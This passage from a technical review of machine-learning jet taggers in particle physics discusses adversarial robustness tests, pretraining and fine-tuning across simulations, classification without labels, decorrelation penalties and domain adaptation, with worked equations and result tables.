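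The improvement was largest for light jets, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance above) for the bottom-against-light score fell from 0.00036 to 0.00006. Both exceptions involved the score that separates charm from bottom jets. The exception in the charm selection arose because the adversarially trained tagger identified charm jets better in recorded data than in simulation. The tagger lost little power in simulation, so weaker separation alone does not explain the better agreement. The same ε may not suit every type of jet, and Stein considers the value used nearly too large for charm.

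CMS has since used input distortions in training its transformer taggers RobustParT and UParT, as Sarkar (2024) describes in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*. UParT is the best CMS tagger for bottom and charm jets, according to *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (2026). Its architecture also differs from that of earlier taggers, so we can't tell from its performance how much the distortions contribute. Sarkar still treats scale factors from recorded data as essential.

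### Whether to count the loss as an uncertainty

In the top-quark test, the efficiency fell from 0.600 to 0.580. If nature differed from the simulation in this way, a physicist who used the simulated efficiency would measure a cross-section about 3% too low. One reason to include such an error in the uncertainty is that the usual checks would not detect it. They compare single inputs, or pairs of inputs through linear correlations, while a network can use relations among many inputs. Nachman and Shimmin argue that repeated failure to attack a network would support the usual practice of ignoring errors in these relations. A successful attack gives only a crude bound on their effect.

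The main argument against this test is that the attack computes the shifts from the network itself. Stein points out that neither nature nor the simulation depends on the tagger, so their differences have no reason to point in the most damaging direction. In the example with 200 inputs, random errors typically changed the mean score by 0.05, while the worst combination changed it by 0.71, about 14 times as much. Real errors are not random in this sense, since a wrong value for the strength of the strong force alters many inputs together, but they need not come close to the worst case.

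The allowed shifts are also generous as estimates of simulation error, because Flek and colleagues base them on detector resolution, the random error of a single measurement, which the simulation already includes. The simulation is wrong only to the extent that it gets this scatter or its centre wrong. The attack also uses each event's true label to choose the direction of the shift, whereas a detector responds only to the particles that reach it.

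In other respects the tests are too narrow to give an upper limit on the loss from simulation errors. They can move the particles in a jet but cannot add or split any, so they leave out much of what differs between parton showers and hadronisation models. The graph network's AUC for quark and gluon jets fell by 0.012 in the shift test. In the generator comparison by Butter and colleagues, changing the test generator moved the AUC at least four times as much. That comparison used a different network, different samples and more detailed inputs, but the gap is large enough to show that a small loss under shifts does not guarantee that a tagger is robust to generator errors.

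Flek and colleagues describe their result as an envelope within an assumed uncertainty model and say it does not imply a bias in nature. Adding it to a measurement as a standard deviation would give it a statistical meaning it lacks. Where physicists can measure the tagger's efficiency in a suitable control region, the scale factor already includes the effect of any simulation errors there. The case for an additional uncertainty is stronger when a result depends on simulation alone, as in a search for a new particle.

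Bechtle and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether to add an uncertainty for small input shifts. Physicists would train a second classifier to recognise shifted events, remove the events it recognises, and compute the fraction of events that still mislead the tagger. They would add no uncertainty if this fraction is within the known physical uncertainties and the second classifier flags the same fraction of recorded and simulated events. Otherwise they would look for an unknown error in the simulation, and consider an additional uncertainty if they found none.

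The rule is hard to apply because the fraction of changed decisions is not an error in an efficiency. If 2% of signal events move above the threshold and 2% move below it, 4% of decisions change but the efficiency stays the same. Bechtle and colleagues did make the comparison with recorded data, using CMS collisions from 2012. At strict thresholds, their classifier accepted about 80% of recorded events as unshifted, nearly the same fraction as for simulated events, although the result for recorded events varied more between trainings. This is evidence that real events do not resemble the shifts the classifier had learned to recognise, but it does not rule out other kinds of error.

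## Pretraining, fine-tuning and training on recorded collisions

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on one simulated sample. Many recent jet networks are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large, general sample of simulated jets. In fine-tuning, physicists continue training it on a smaller sample made for the task at hand, often from a different simulation. A network pretrained once for many later tasks is called a foundation model. With two stages, a fast simulation can supply the hundreds of millions of jets that a large network needs, and a slower, more accurate one only the last few thousand. Physicists can also use recorded collisions in either stage, which are free of simulation errors but have no labels.

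### How two simulations shape one network

Physicists pretrain many of these networks on JetClass, a public sample of 125 million jets of ten types, simulated with Pythia and with Delphes in its CMS configuration. The network has a large body, which turns a jet into a list of numbers, and a small head, which turns those numbers into an answer. During pretraining it learns one or more general tasks, such as classifying the ten jet types, generating new jets, or predicting the properties of particles hidden from it (masked particle modelling). For fine-tuning, physicists keep the weights of the body, replace the last layer of the head and train on labeled jets from the second sample, usually with small weight updates. They can also freeze the body and update only the head.

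A network pretrained on one simulation and fine-tuned on another can absorb assumptions from both. Pretraining favors any feature that helps in the first simulation, including features absent from real collisions, and does nothing to preserve information that the pretraining task does not need. Fine-tuning then replaces some of what the network learned with features of the second simulation and, if the fine-tuning sample is small, with random fluctuations in that sample.

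A simplified calculation shows how the two mix. Suppose that along one direction in the space of weights, the fine-tuning loss is h(w − ŵ)²/2, where ŵ is the value that fits the fine-tuning sample best and h measures how strongly the sample constrains it. Starting from the pretrained value w₀, t training steps of size η give

w_t = ŵ + (1 − ηh)ᵗ (w₀ − ŵ).

After 1,000 steps of size 0.01, a direction with h = 1 ends almost exactly at ŵ, and its pretrained value is lost. A direction with h = 0.01 is still at 90% of its original distance from ŵ. The network is therefore determined by the second simulation in directions where the fine-tuning sample strongly affects the loss, and by the first simulation in the other directions. Longer training or larger steps bring more directions close to ŵ.

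As with any classifier, wrong features learned from either simulation reduce discriminating power, but they bias a measurement only if the physicist also mispredicts the efficiencies.

### Choosing the pretraining task

Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, compared seven ways to pretrain a network, using classification, generation and masked particle modelling alone and in every combination. They pretrained networks with about 100,000, 7 million and 51 million parameters on 100 million JetClass jets, then fine-tuned each one to separate top jets from ordinary jets in a public benchmark sample. They fine-tuned on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1.2 million labelled jets, repeated each fine-tuning three times, and measured background rejection at a signal efficiency of 30%.

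With all 1.2 million labeled jets, pretraining on classification alone gave the highest rejection at every network size. With 10,000 labeled jets, classification combined with masked particle modelling was best at every size. Pretraining on generation alone never did better than training from scratch. For the smallest network, more pretraining jets clearly raised the rejection when 1.2 million labeled jets were available, but with 10,000 most of the seven versions did not improve. The main exception was masked particle modelling alone.

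Longer pretraining did not always help either. Elsharkawy and colleagues fine-tuned two 51-million-parameter networks from states saved at different points in pretraining. Rejection after fine-tuning peaked well before the pretraining loss stopped falling, then levelled off or declined. This would be expected if late pretraining fits details specific to JetClass, although they fine-tuned each saved state only once. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this problem would not show up in a JetClass validation sample, because the loss there is still falling.

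Hallin, Kasieczka and Rose (2026), in *OmniX*, pretrained a network to classify and generate jets at the same time, then tested it on the same benchmark without fine-tuning (a zero-shot test). The benchmark lists only the momentum of each particle, so they withheld particle types and track displacements in about half of the pretraining examples. Without fine-tuning, OmniX rejected more background than the same network trained from scratch on all 1.2 million benchmark jets. Fine-tuning on 1,000 labeled jets improved OmniX further, while the network trained from scratch on that many jets barely separated the classes. Fine-tuned on all the jets, the version pretrained only on JetClass reached a background rejection of 3,079 ± 49. The largest version of OmniLearned, a jet model pretrained on about a billion jets, reached 3,486 ± 157 with more than four times as many parameters, but the AUCs of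 the two differ by only 0.0001.

The comparison with training from scratch probably overstates the gain from pretraining, since a network with 97 million parameters easily overfits 1.2 million jets. The test of transfer is also easy, because JetClass already contains labeled top jets and ordinary jets, and Pythia and Delphes produced both samples. The samples differ in detector settings and momentum range, but not in the type of shower or hadronisation model. Good zero-shot results are therefore weak evidence of how a network pretrained on Pythia would perform on Herwig jets or real ones.

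### Fine-tuning on few labels

Fine-tuning can fail even when the simulation stays the same. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Pretraining on boosted boson decays for polarization tagging of hadronic W bosons*, used the same simulation chain for pretraining and fine-tuning, so only the task and the number of labels changed. The fine-tuning task was to separate longitudinally from transversely polarised W bosons. Jets from these two spin states have the same mass and two dense cores, and differ mainly in the decay angle, which determines how the cores share the energy. Even a tagger given the true angle would reach an AUC of only 0.660.

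Bhattacharya pretrained a network with 3 million parameters on 10 million jets from W, Z and Higgs bosons, top quarks, and light quarks and gluons. None of them had a polarisation label. The comparison included the same network with OmniLearned's published pretraining, and a boosted decision tree (a classifier built from many small sequences of cuts) with 21 hand-built quantities. Each network trained three times on every sample. The mean AUCs were:

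| Tagger | 1,000 labeled jets per class | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision tree | 0.638 | 0.648 | 0.652 |
| Network from scratch | 0.626 | 0.644 | 0.655 |
| OmniLearned pretraining, all weights fine-tuned | 0.620 | 0.647 | 0.657 |
| Classification pretraining, all weights fine-tuned | 0.628 | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| Classification pretraining, body frozen | 0.631 | 0.649 | 0.657 |
| Generation pretraining, all weights fine-tuned | 0.578 | 0.636 | 0.652 |
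| Classification and generation, all weights fine-tuned | 0.592 | 0.647 | 0.658 |

With 1,000 jets per class, the decision tree had the highest mean AUC. The mean of 0.592 comes from three trainings that gave 0.537, 0.627 and 0.612, so running only one could have led to very different conclusions about pretraining. Part of the scatter may come from choosing when to stop training, because the validation sample was as small as the training sample, and 1,000 jets per class determine an AUC only to about 0.013.

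With 1,000 jets per class, freezing the body of the OmniLearned network gave an AUC 0.012 higher than fine-tuning the whole network. With 20,000 or more, full fine-tuning was better by 0.004 to 0.006. Once several thousand labeled jets were available, pretraining gave a modest but consistent gain, and a network trained from scratch needed about two to three times as many labeled jets to match the pretrained one.

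With more labels, the networks also learned a feature specific to the sample. Transverse W bosons in this production process are mostly left-handed, so a particular quark from their decay tends to be the more energetic one, while longitudinal bosons have no such preference. With 50,000 jets per class, the best fully fine-tuned networks had partly learned to recognise that quark. At the same decay angle, they accepted 11 to 13 percentage points fewer longitudinal jets when that quark was the more energetic one. With 1,000 jets per class, the difference was at most 5 points. The feature is real, but the mixture of spin states depends on how the W bosons were produced. A physicist who applies the tagger to another process with efficiencies from this one could therefore get a biased result.

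### From fast to full simulation

Physicists would like to train on fast simulation and use the network on fully simulated or recorded jets. Kumari and Sarkar (2026) tested this without fine-tuning in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation Z′→tt̄ Search*. They trained seven taggers on JetClass and applied them to a simulated search for a Z′ boson, a hypothetical heavy particle that decays to a top quark and its antiparticle. The search used Geant4 simulation of the CMS detector with realistic pileup, the additional proton collisions that overlap with the one of interest. It covered six Z′ masses between 1.2 and 2.5 TeV, which gave top jets of different momenta.

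| Tagger | AUC on JetClass | Mean AUC in the search |
|---|---|---|
| UParT (transformer) | 0.996 | 0.911 |
| ParT (transformer) | 0.994 | 0.927 |
| GloParT (transformer) | 0.993 | 0.928 |
| ParticleNet | 0.982 | 0.897 |
| Two networks that read jet images | 0.980 and 0.981 | 0.896 |
| Boosted decision tree | 0.972 | 0.887 |

All the AUCs fell by 0.065 to 0.085, and the transformers still performed best as a group. Most of the fall probably comes from the selection of jets and has little to do with detector simulation. Every top jet in JetClass contains all three decay quarks, whereas the search also selects jets that contain only one or two. At a Z′ mass of 1.2 TeV, only 44% of the signal jets contained all three. On those jets alone, the AUCs were between 0.953 and 0.988, much closer to the JetClass values. Pileup had only a modest effect.

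The order of the taggers carried over better than the size of the gaps between them. The mean AUCs of the best transformer and the decision tree differed by only 0.04, but the transformer's expected significance was 1.3 times the decision tree's with a threshold that rejects 90% of the background, and 3.3 times with one that rejects 99.9%. Many signal jets had a transverse momentum above 1,000 GeV, the upper limit of JetClass, and the transformers kept their performance better on these jets. This could be due to the architecture, but the decision tree and the image networks also received fewer particles per jet in the search than in training, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to them.

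Kumari and Sarkar recalculated the thresholds and efficiencies on the full simulation, so their study measures how well the taggers separate the classes, not the error from applying efficiencies measured on JetClass. They did not train any tagger on the full simulation, so it is unclear how much of the loss a better-matched training sample would recover. Both samples used Pythia for the shower and hadronisation, and the study used no recorded collisions.

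Schott and Flek (2026) make the missing comparison in *Transfer Learning Across Fast- and Full-Simulation Domains in High-Energy Physics*. They pretrained three networks on a Delphes simulation of an ATLAS-like detector. The tasks, which resemble those in the previous section's shift tests, were separating top-quark pairs from W pairs, separating quark from gluon jets, and estimating missing transverse energy. They then retrained the networks on samples of different sizes from a CMS-like Delphes simulation and from ATLAS's own Geant4 simulation, and trained the same networks from scratch on those samples. The pretrained networks did better in all three tasks and typically needed about half as many events to reach the same performance. Even the largest network had far fewer parameters than a foundation model, so the benefit does not depend on a very large model.

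Schott and Flek expected freezing the early layers to help when the two simulations are similar and hurt when they differ a lot. Their two simulations differ a lot. The fully simulated events have more jets, and more energetic ones, because the simulations also use different generators.

That change of generator can also introduce a production artefact of the kind described earlier. In the fast simulation, Pythia produced both top pairs and W pairs. In the full simulation, the top pairs come from Pythia showers and the W pairs from Sherpa, so a retrained network could separate them partly by differences between the generators. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but a factor of two in sample size does not rule it out.

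Pretraining helps more when labeled events are scarcer. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis*, pretrained EveNet, a network that reads whole collisions, on 500 million simulated events without pileup. They then fine-tuned it to find a hypothetical heavy particle in fully simulated CMS events with pileup, using only about 1,000 to 10,000 signal events for each possible mass. They measured the signal efficiency divided by the square root of the background efficiency, the factor by which a selection multiplies the significance s/√b. EveNet's best value was on average about 50% higher than that of the same network trained from scratch and 20% higher than that of a boosted decision tree. The network trained from scratch did not consistently beat the decision tree.

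### Pretraining on a stand-in for recorded jets

All of these networks were trained only on simulation. Masked particle modelling and similar tasks need no labels, so physicists could instead pretrain on recorded jets and use simulation only for fine-tuning. The body of the network would then learn what real jets look like before training on simulated ones.

Hao, Kansal and colleagues (2025), in *RINO*, tried out this plan with two simulated samples. JetClass played the part of recorded data, and JetNet, another public sample, played the part of simulation. They pretrained on ordinary JetClass jets, which dominate real data, without using labels. In this method, an algorithm groups the particles of a jet into different numbers of clusters, from one to 64, which resembles looking at the jet at different stages of its shower. The network learns to give similar descriptions of all these versions.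 Hao and colleagues then fine-tuned on labeled JetNet jets to recognise top jets, and finally tested on JetClass. For comparison, they trained the same networks from scratch on JetNet. The table gives the fraction of jets classified correctly, for the version with the simplest head:

| Parameters | From scratch, tested on JetClass | Pretrained, tested on JetClass | From scratch, tested on JetNet | Pretrained, tested on JetNet |
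|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.910 | 0.858 |
| 200,000 | 0.551 | 0.810 | 0.910 | 0.864 |
| 1 million | 0.595 | 0.778 | 0.910 | 0.857 |
| 5 million | 0.629 | 0.804 | 0.910 | 0.868 |

Pretraining raised the accuracy on JetClass, which stood in for real data, by 15 to 26 percentage points and lowered it on JetNet, the simulation used for fine-tuning, by 4 to 5. A physicist who checked only JetNet would have preferred the networks without pretraining, which were far less accurate on JetClass.

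The size of the gain depends on how badly the networks trained from scratch failed. They classified 55% to 63% of JetClass jets correctly, not far above guessing, compared with 91% of JetNet jets. In the generator swaps described earlier, the choice of training sample changed the AUC by a few percent at most. JetNet and JetClass evidently differ much more than samples from two generators do, and at least part of the difference is unrelated to simulation errors. For example, JetNet jets have a transverse momentum of about 1 TeV, while JetClass jets have between 0.5 and 1 TeV. Accuracy also depends on a fixed decision threshold, so a shift in the scores can lower it even if the network still ranks the jets well.

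Fine-tuning still taught the networks some of JetNet's features. Before fine-tuning, Hao and colleagues classified JetClass jets by comparing the pretrained network's representation of each jet with those of its 20 nearest neighbours, which had known JetClass labels. The accuracy was about 0.86 at every network size. After fine-tuning on JetNet labels, it was 5 to 12 points lower. The pretrained networks held information about JetClass top jets that training on JetNet did not use. Hao and colleagues reduced this loss by first training only the head, with the body frozen, and then updating all the weights in small steps. More aggressive fine-tuning often overfitted.

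### Classification without labels

The labels can come from recorded data too, if physicists do not insist on knowing the type of each event. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, start from two recorded samples M₁ and M₂ that contain the same two classes in different proportions. If f₁ and f₂ are the signal fractions, with f₁ larger than f₂, the densities of the samples are

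p_M₁(x) = f₁ p_S(x) + (1 − f₁) p_B(x),

p_M₂(x) = f₂ p_S(x) + (1 − f₂) p_B(x).

Physicists train an ordinary classifier to tell the samples apart. The label of an event is the sample it belongs to, which they always know. The resulting classifier is also the best one for separating signal from background. To prove this, divide both densities by p_B and write r for the likelihood ratio p_S/p_B:

p_M₁/p_M₂ = (f₁ r + 1 − f₁)/(f₂ r + 1 − f₂).

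The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to r is

(f₁ − f₂)/(f₂ r + 1 − f₂)²,

which is positive because f₁ is larger than f₂. The ratio between the samples therefore rises whenever r rises, and both ratios put events in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on either one gives the best possible selection. The fractions do not have to be known for this, only different. Since p_S and p_B are now nature's densities, errors in the simulation no longer cost any power.

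Choosing a working point does require the fractions. If the classifier accepts a fraction P₁ of the first sample and P₂ of the second, then P₁ = f₁ε_S + (1 − f₁)ε_B and P₂ = f₂ε_S + (1 − f₂)ε_B. Solving for the efficiencies gives

ε_S = [(1 − f₂)P₁ − (1 − f₁)P₂]/(f₁ − f₂), ε_B = (f₁P₂ − f₂P₁)/(f₁ − f₂).

With signal fractions f₁ = 0.7 and f₂ = 0.3 and pass rates P₁ = 0.41 and P₂ = 0.29, the signal efficiency is 50% and the background efficiency 20%. Wrongly taking f₁ to be 0.65 would give 53% and 18.7%. If the fractions come from simulation, an error there can therefore bias the measured efficiencies. Metodiev and colleagues argue that this is a smaller risk, since the fractions depend mostly on the hard scattering, which physicists understand better than the inside of a jet. Under further conditions, physicists can estimate the fractions from the mixtures, as they do with jet topics.

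The proof assumes that each class looks the same in both samples, so that signal in M₁ has the same density p_S as signal in M₂. This is rarely exact, because physicists obtain different mixtures by selecting different kinds of collision. Let z be some feature unrelated to the class, such as the amount of pileup, with density q₁(z) in the first sample and q₂(z) in the second. The classifier then learns

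[q₁(z)/q₂(z)] × (f₁ r + 1 − f₁)/(f₂ r + 1 − f₂),

and the first factor spoils the order. How much it does so depends on the fractions. For f₁ = 0.7 and f₂ = 0.3, the second factor runs from 0.43 for pure background to 2.33 for pure signal, a range of 5.4. For f₁ = 0.55 and f₂ = 0.45, it runs only from 0.82 to 1.22. A value of z that is 50% more common in the first sample than in the second would then count for as much as the whole difference between signal and background. Matching the momentum spectra of the samples, or leaving features like z out of the inputs, reduces the problem but cannot guarantee that no difference remains.

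Similar fractions also make training harder, because the two samples are then almost alike. In a test with one Gaussian feature and f₂ = 1 − f₁, Metodiev and colleagues found that the method matched training on true labels only with enough events and with f₁ far enough from 0.5. They point out that the proof covers only two classes, and that a classifier trained on one kind of collision may not be optimal for another. The method also does not work directly for a search if the recorded data contain none of the signal.

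### Networks that have seen real collisions

Physicists have also pretrained on recorded jets. Amram, Anzalone and colleagues (2024), in *Aspen Open Jets*, collected 178 million jets with transverse momenta above 300 GeV from collisions that CMS recorded in 2016. They estimated from simulation that about 130,000 of these, fewer than one in a thousand, come from top quarks. They pretrained a network to predict a jet's particles one after another, then fine-tuned it to generate simulated JetClass jets. The pretrained network needed fewer JetClass jets than one trained from scratch to generate both ordinary jets and top jets well.

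This shows that what a network learns from real jets carries over to simulated ones, but the test involved no classification, and the jets the network had to reproduce were simulated. In recorded samples, dead detector cells are visible in the particle directions, and the momentum spectrum depends on the triggers that decide which collisions CMS keeps. A network can learn these effects as easily as it learns a simulator's artefacts, although a tagger for the same detector would encounter them again in its own data. Hao and colleagues report that an earlier study, which pretrained on real collisions and fine-tuned on simulation, found no consistent gain over leaving the body frozen. OmniLearned's billion pretraining jets combine the Aspen jets with several simulated samples, so its results do not isolate the effect of the Aspen jets.

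Hsu and colleagues went in the opposite direction, from simulated pretraining to recorded data. They looked for the upsilon, a known meson made of a bottom quark and its antiquark, in 2016 CMS collisions where two oppositely charged muons were surrounded by other particles. Ordinary selections exclude these events because the background is large. The method has four steps.

1. Fine-tune the pretrained network to generate background, using 10,640 recorded events whose muon-pair mass lies on either side of the upsilon region.
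2. Generate background events inside the region, and correct them so that mass and momentum balance are right.
3. Train a boosted decision tree to separate the 1,692 recorded events in the region from the generated ones.
4. Convert its score into a signal-to-background ratio, weight each event by this ratio, and look for a peak in the mass spectrum.

Step 3 is classification without labels with f₂ = 0, since the generated sample contains only background. The assumption that background looks the same in both samples now depends on how accurately the network generates it. The median correction needed was 11.6% for the pretrained network and 74.4% for the one trained from scratch. The median significance of the upsilon was 7.6 standard deviations with pretraining and 1.5 without, compared with 6.4 in an earlier published analysis. Hsu and colleagues found no significant peak when they applied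 the method to pairs of muons with the same charge, which an upsilon cannot produce.

This is direct evidence that pretraining on simulation can help with real collisions. The simulation affects the result only through the starting weights of the generating network, and a false peak created by the method would probably have shown up in the muon pairs of equal charge. The search doesn't need a simulated signal efficiency, because the evidence is a peak in recorded data. Converting the number of upsilons into a production rate would again require knowing what fraction of them the selection accepts.

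## Training a classifier to ignore uncertain features of the simulation

Physicists can also keep the simulated labels but change the training objective so that the classifier's score depends as little as possible on a feature they do not trust. They call this decorrelation. The feature may be a property of each event, such as the jet's mass, or a setting of the simulation, such as the amount of pileup or the choice of event generator.

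Leaving an uncertain feature out of the inputs is often not enough to make a classifier ignore it. Kasieczka and Shih (2020) point out in *DisCo Fever* that many other inputs vary with a jet's mass, so a flexible network can learn the mass even if it is not an input.

### A loss with a penalty for dependence

Let f(x) be the score of an event with inputs x, and let m be the feature that the score should ignore. Ghosh and Nachman write the loss for decorrelation in a general form:

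L = Σ_signal ℓ(f(x_i), 1) + Σ_background w(m_i) ℓ(f(x_i), 0) + λ Σ_background D(f(x_i), m_i).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy of ordinary training, w(m) is a weight for each background event, and D is a penalty that grows as the score and m become more dependent. The number λ sets how much separating power the training gives up for independence. Setting w = 1 and λ = 0 recovers ordinary training. The last sum is schematic, because dependence is a property of a sample, so the training has to compute the penalty from a whole batch of events. The penalty can also be applied to signal events if an analysis needs it.

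| Method | Weight w(m) | Penalty D |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, or planing | p_S(m)/p_B(m) | none |
| Adversary network | 1 | minus the loss of a second network that infers m from the score |
| Distance correlation | 1 | a measure of any dependence between m and the score |
| Histogram penalty | 1 | the change in the score's histogram when an uncertain input shifts |

Planing is the same reweighting that ATLAS used to remove the bumps in its simulated momentum spectrum. The network can still use m in combination with other inputs, so planing does not guarantee that its output is independent of m. Planing also has no λ to adjust, so it gives a single compromise between separation and independence.

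### Adversary networks

An adversary network can infer the unwanted quantity z better than by guessing only if the classifier's score contains information about z. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, train the two networks against each other on

E = L_f − λ L_r,

where L_f is the classifier's loss and L_r is the adversary's loss in predicting z. Training alternates between two steps.

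1. Keep the classifier fixed and update the adversary several times to lower L_r.
2. Keep the adversary fixed and update the classifier once to lower E, which means separating signal from background well while making the adversary's task hard.

The proof that this works uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a quantity is. Take λ = 1. For a given classifier, the loss of the best possible adversary equals H(Z|f), the uncertainty about z that remains once the score is known. The classifier therefore minimises L_f − H(Z|f). Its own loss cannot fall below H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the true label given all the inputs. H(Z|f) cannot exceed H(Z), the uncertainty about z without the score. So

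E ≥ H(Y|X) − H(Z),

and equality requires an optimal classifier whose score is independent of z. Often no such classifier exists, and λ then sets the compromise. The proof also assumes that the adversary reaches its best possible state at every step. Louppe and colleagues do not prove that training with a limited number of updates gets there.

They illustrate the compromise with two features. Background events centre on (0, 0), with unit variances and a correlation of −0.5 between the features. Signal events centre on (1, 1 + z), with unit variances and no correlation, and z is an unknown number of typical size 1. Two simple selections show what is at stake:

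| Selection | Signal efficiency, z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | Background efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two features above 2 | 24% | 50% | 76% | 2.3% |
| First feature above 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 15.9% |

The signal efficiency of a threshold on the first feature does not depend on z, but the threshold accepts seven times as much background. With adversarial training, the network became more like such a threshold. Its lines of equal score became nearly vertical, so the score hardly depended on the second feature.

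Louppe and colleagues also tested the method on W boson jets, with pileup as the unwanted quantity. The setup was partly artificial, since events had either no pileup or an average of 50 overlapping collisions. They required the classifier's output to be independent of pileup only for background jets, and calculated the expected significance for 100 signal and 1,000 background events, including the uncertainty due to pileup. The best significance rose from 7 without the adversary to 7.8 at λ = 10. It was lower at λ = 500 than at λ = 10 because the classifier had lost too much of its ability to separate signal from background.

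### Penalties without a second network

Adversarial training can be unstable. The two networks pull E in opposite directions, and physicists have to tune the settings of both together. Kasieczka and Shih replace the adversary with a formula. Take three randomly chosen background jets with masses X, X′ and X″ and scores Y, Y′ and Y″. The squared distance covariance is

dCov²(X, Y) = ⟨|X − X′| |Y − Y′|⟩ + ⟨|X − X′|⟩⟨|Y − Y′|⟩ − 2⟨|X − X′| |Y − Y″|⟩,

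where the angle brackets are averages over jets. If mass and score are independent, all the averages factorise and the terms cancel. The converse also holds, so a value of zero guarantees independence. Dividing by dCov(X, X) dCov(Y, Y) gives the squared distance correlation, a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the penalty.

The ordinary linear correlation coefficient is unsuitable because it can be zero even when the score depends strongly on the mass, for example when the score is high for masses near 80 GeV and low on either side.

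In Kasieczka and Shih's simulated W boson test, modelled on an earlier ATLAS study, distance correlation and the adversary rejected about as much background as each other for the same degree of independence from the mass. This held for a network with hand-built inputs and for a stronger one that reads jet images, though the image network lost its advantage when they required the strongest independence. The adversary more than doubled the number of settings to tune, while distance correlation added only one, λ. Planing also did well, but they note that its success depends on how the mass varies with the other inputs.

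Wunsch, Jörger and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing the dependence of the neural network function to systematic uncertainties*, penalise the quantity that enters most fits, the histogram of scores. For each batch they fill one histogram with the original events and one with the shifted events, and add λΛ to the loss, where

Λ = (1/n) Σ_k [(N_k − N′_k)/N_k]².

N_k and N′_k are the original and shifted counts in bin k, and n is the number of bins. Ordinary counts jump when an event crosses a bin edge, so they have no useful gradient for training. Each event therefore contributes to nearby bins through a smooth Gaussian function. Physicists can apply the shift through event weights instead of simulating the shifted events.

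Their main example separates Higgs bosons that decay to two tau leptons from background, with a 3% uncertainty on the transverse momentum of one tau. The penalty worked as intended, but the measurement got worse:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty on the signal strength | 13.4% | 19.3% |
| Uncertainty from the tau momentum | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Total | 15% | 19% |
| Significance | 6.7 | 5.2 |

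The classifier had largely stopped using the tau momentum, which helps to separate signal from background. With about five times as many events, the total uncertainty would be the same with and without decorrelation, assuming that the uncertainty from the tau momentum did not shrink with more data. With even more events, decorrelation would give the smaller total. The penalty also cannot remove the uncertainty from a shift that changes the number of background events but hardly changes their properties, because such a shift affects the result whatever score the classifier uses.

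### Adapting to a second simulation

The unwanted quantity can also be the sample that an event comes from. The adversary is then trained to tell two samples apart, and the classifier learns to use features that look alike in both. Computer scientists call the samples domains and the method domain adaptation. Only one domain needs signal and background labels, so the other can consist of recorded collisions.

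Most of these networks have a shared body and two heads. One head separates signal from background and trains on the labeled domain, while the domain head guesses which domain an event belongs to and trains on both. Between the body and the domain head sits a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the numbers passing forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient coming back. The weights w of the body therefore follow the gradient

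∂L_class/∂w − λ ∂L_domain/∂w.

Training updates the domain head to distinguish the domains better, and updates the body to make them harder to distinguish. If the adaptation succeeds, the domain head does no better than chance, and its cross-entropy settles at ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

*Adversarial domain adaptation to reduce sample bias* (Clavijo, Glaysher and colleagues, 2020) applied this to Higgs bosons produced together with a top-quark pair. When the Higgs boson decays to two bottom quarks, the signal looks much the same as a top pair with two additional bottom quarks from QCD. In the ATLAS analysis that the study follows, the largest uncertainty was the difference between simulations of this background.

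Clavijo and colleagues described each event with 41 quantities after a Delphes simulation. Both domains used the same signal simulation but different background simulations. The labeled domain used MadGraph, which calculates the hard scattering, with Herwig 6 and Pythia 6 for the showers, and the unlabeled domain used the generator Powheg with Pythia 8. They set the signal fraction in the unlabeled domain to 5%, as expected in recorded data, and used its hidden labels only for the final test. The table also gives the signal purity, the fraction of accepted events that are signal, at a signal efficiency of 50%. The uncertainty on the purity is the difference in purity between the two domains.

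| Training | AUC, labeled domain | AUC, unlabeled domain | Signal purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.148 ± 0.069 |
| Adversary, cross-entropy loss for the domain head | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.137 ± 0.005 |
| Adversary, linear loss for the domain head | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.1369 ± 0.0004 |

Adaptation raised the AUC in the unlabeled domain by 0.10 on the same test events, so most of the ordinary classifier's failure there came from its training. That loss is large compared with the quark/gluon training swaps described earlier, where it was at most 0.029. If nature resembled the unlabeled simulation, adaptation would recover the lost 0.10.

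In the purity column, the relative uncertainty due to the background model falls from 47% to 4% or 0.3%, but this is harder to interpret because the adversarial training was designed to remove the very difference that this uncertainty measures. Clavijo and colleagues had no third background simulation on which to test whether the classifier had become less sensitive to background errors in general.

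They also found that the training could be unstable. An optimiser that builds up momentum from past updates made the loss oscillate, so they switched to one without momentum. In 3,000 trainings, the loss suddenly jumped to huge values in about 0.7% of cases with the cross-entropy version and 1.6% with the linear version, though the linear version was otherwise more consistent from one training to the next. To choose λ without using the hidden labels, they found the values that made the score distributions in the two domains most alike, then took the one with the highest AUC in the labeled domain.

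### Locating neutrino collisions

Physicists have tested the same method outside colliders. MINERvA, a neutrino beam experiment at Fermilab in the United States, measures how neutrinos scatter from nuclei such as carbon, iron and lead. Neutrinos leave no track, so physicists infer from the outgoing particles which layer of the detector a neutrino struck. In *Reducing model bias in a deep learning classifier*, Perdue, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) trained an image network to choose among 11 segments of the detector. The network was right more often than the older method based on tracks. For example, among events assigned to one of the solid targets, the fraction that truly came from that target rose from 78% to 94%.

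The network also appeared to have learned to assign doubtful events to the dense targets, where more neutrinos interact. That helps if the simulated interaction rates are right, but the experiment is meant to measure those rates.

Nobody knows the true origin of a recorded neutrino event, so Perdue and colleagues tested domain adaptation on altered simulations. They trained on 1.2 million labeled events and gave the adversary 1.2 million unlabeled events from a different simulation, on which they then tested the network. They made three such changes:

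- They changed the energy spectrum of the neutrino beam. This made almost no difference to the accuracy, with or without the adversary.
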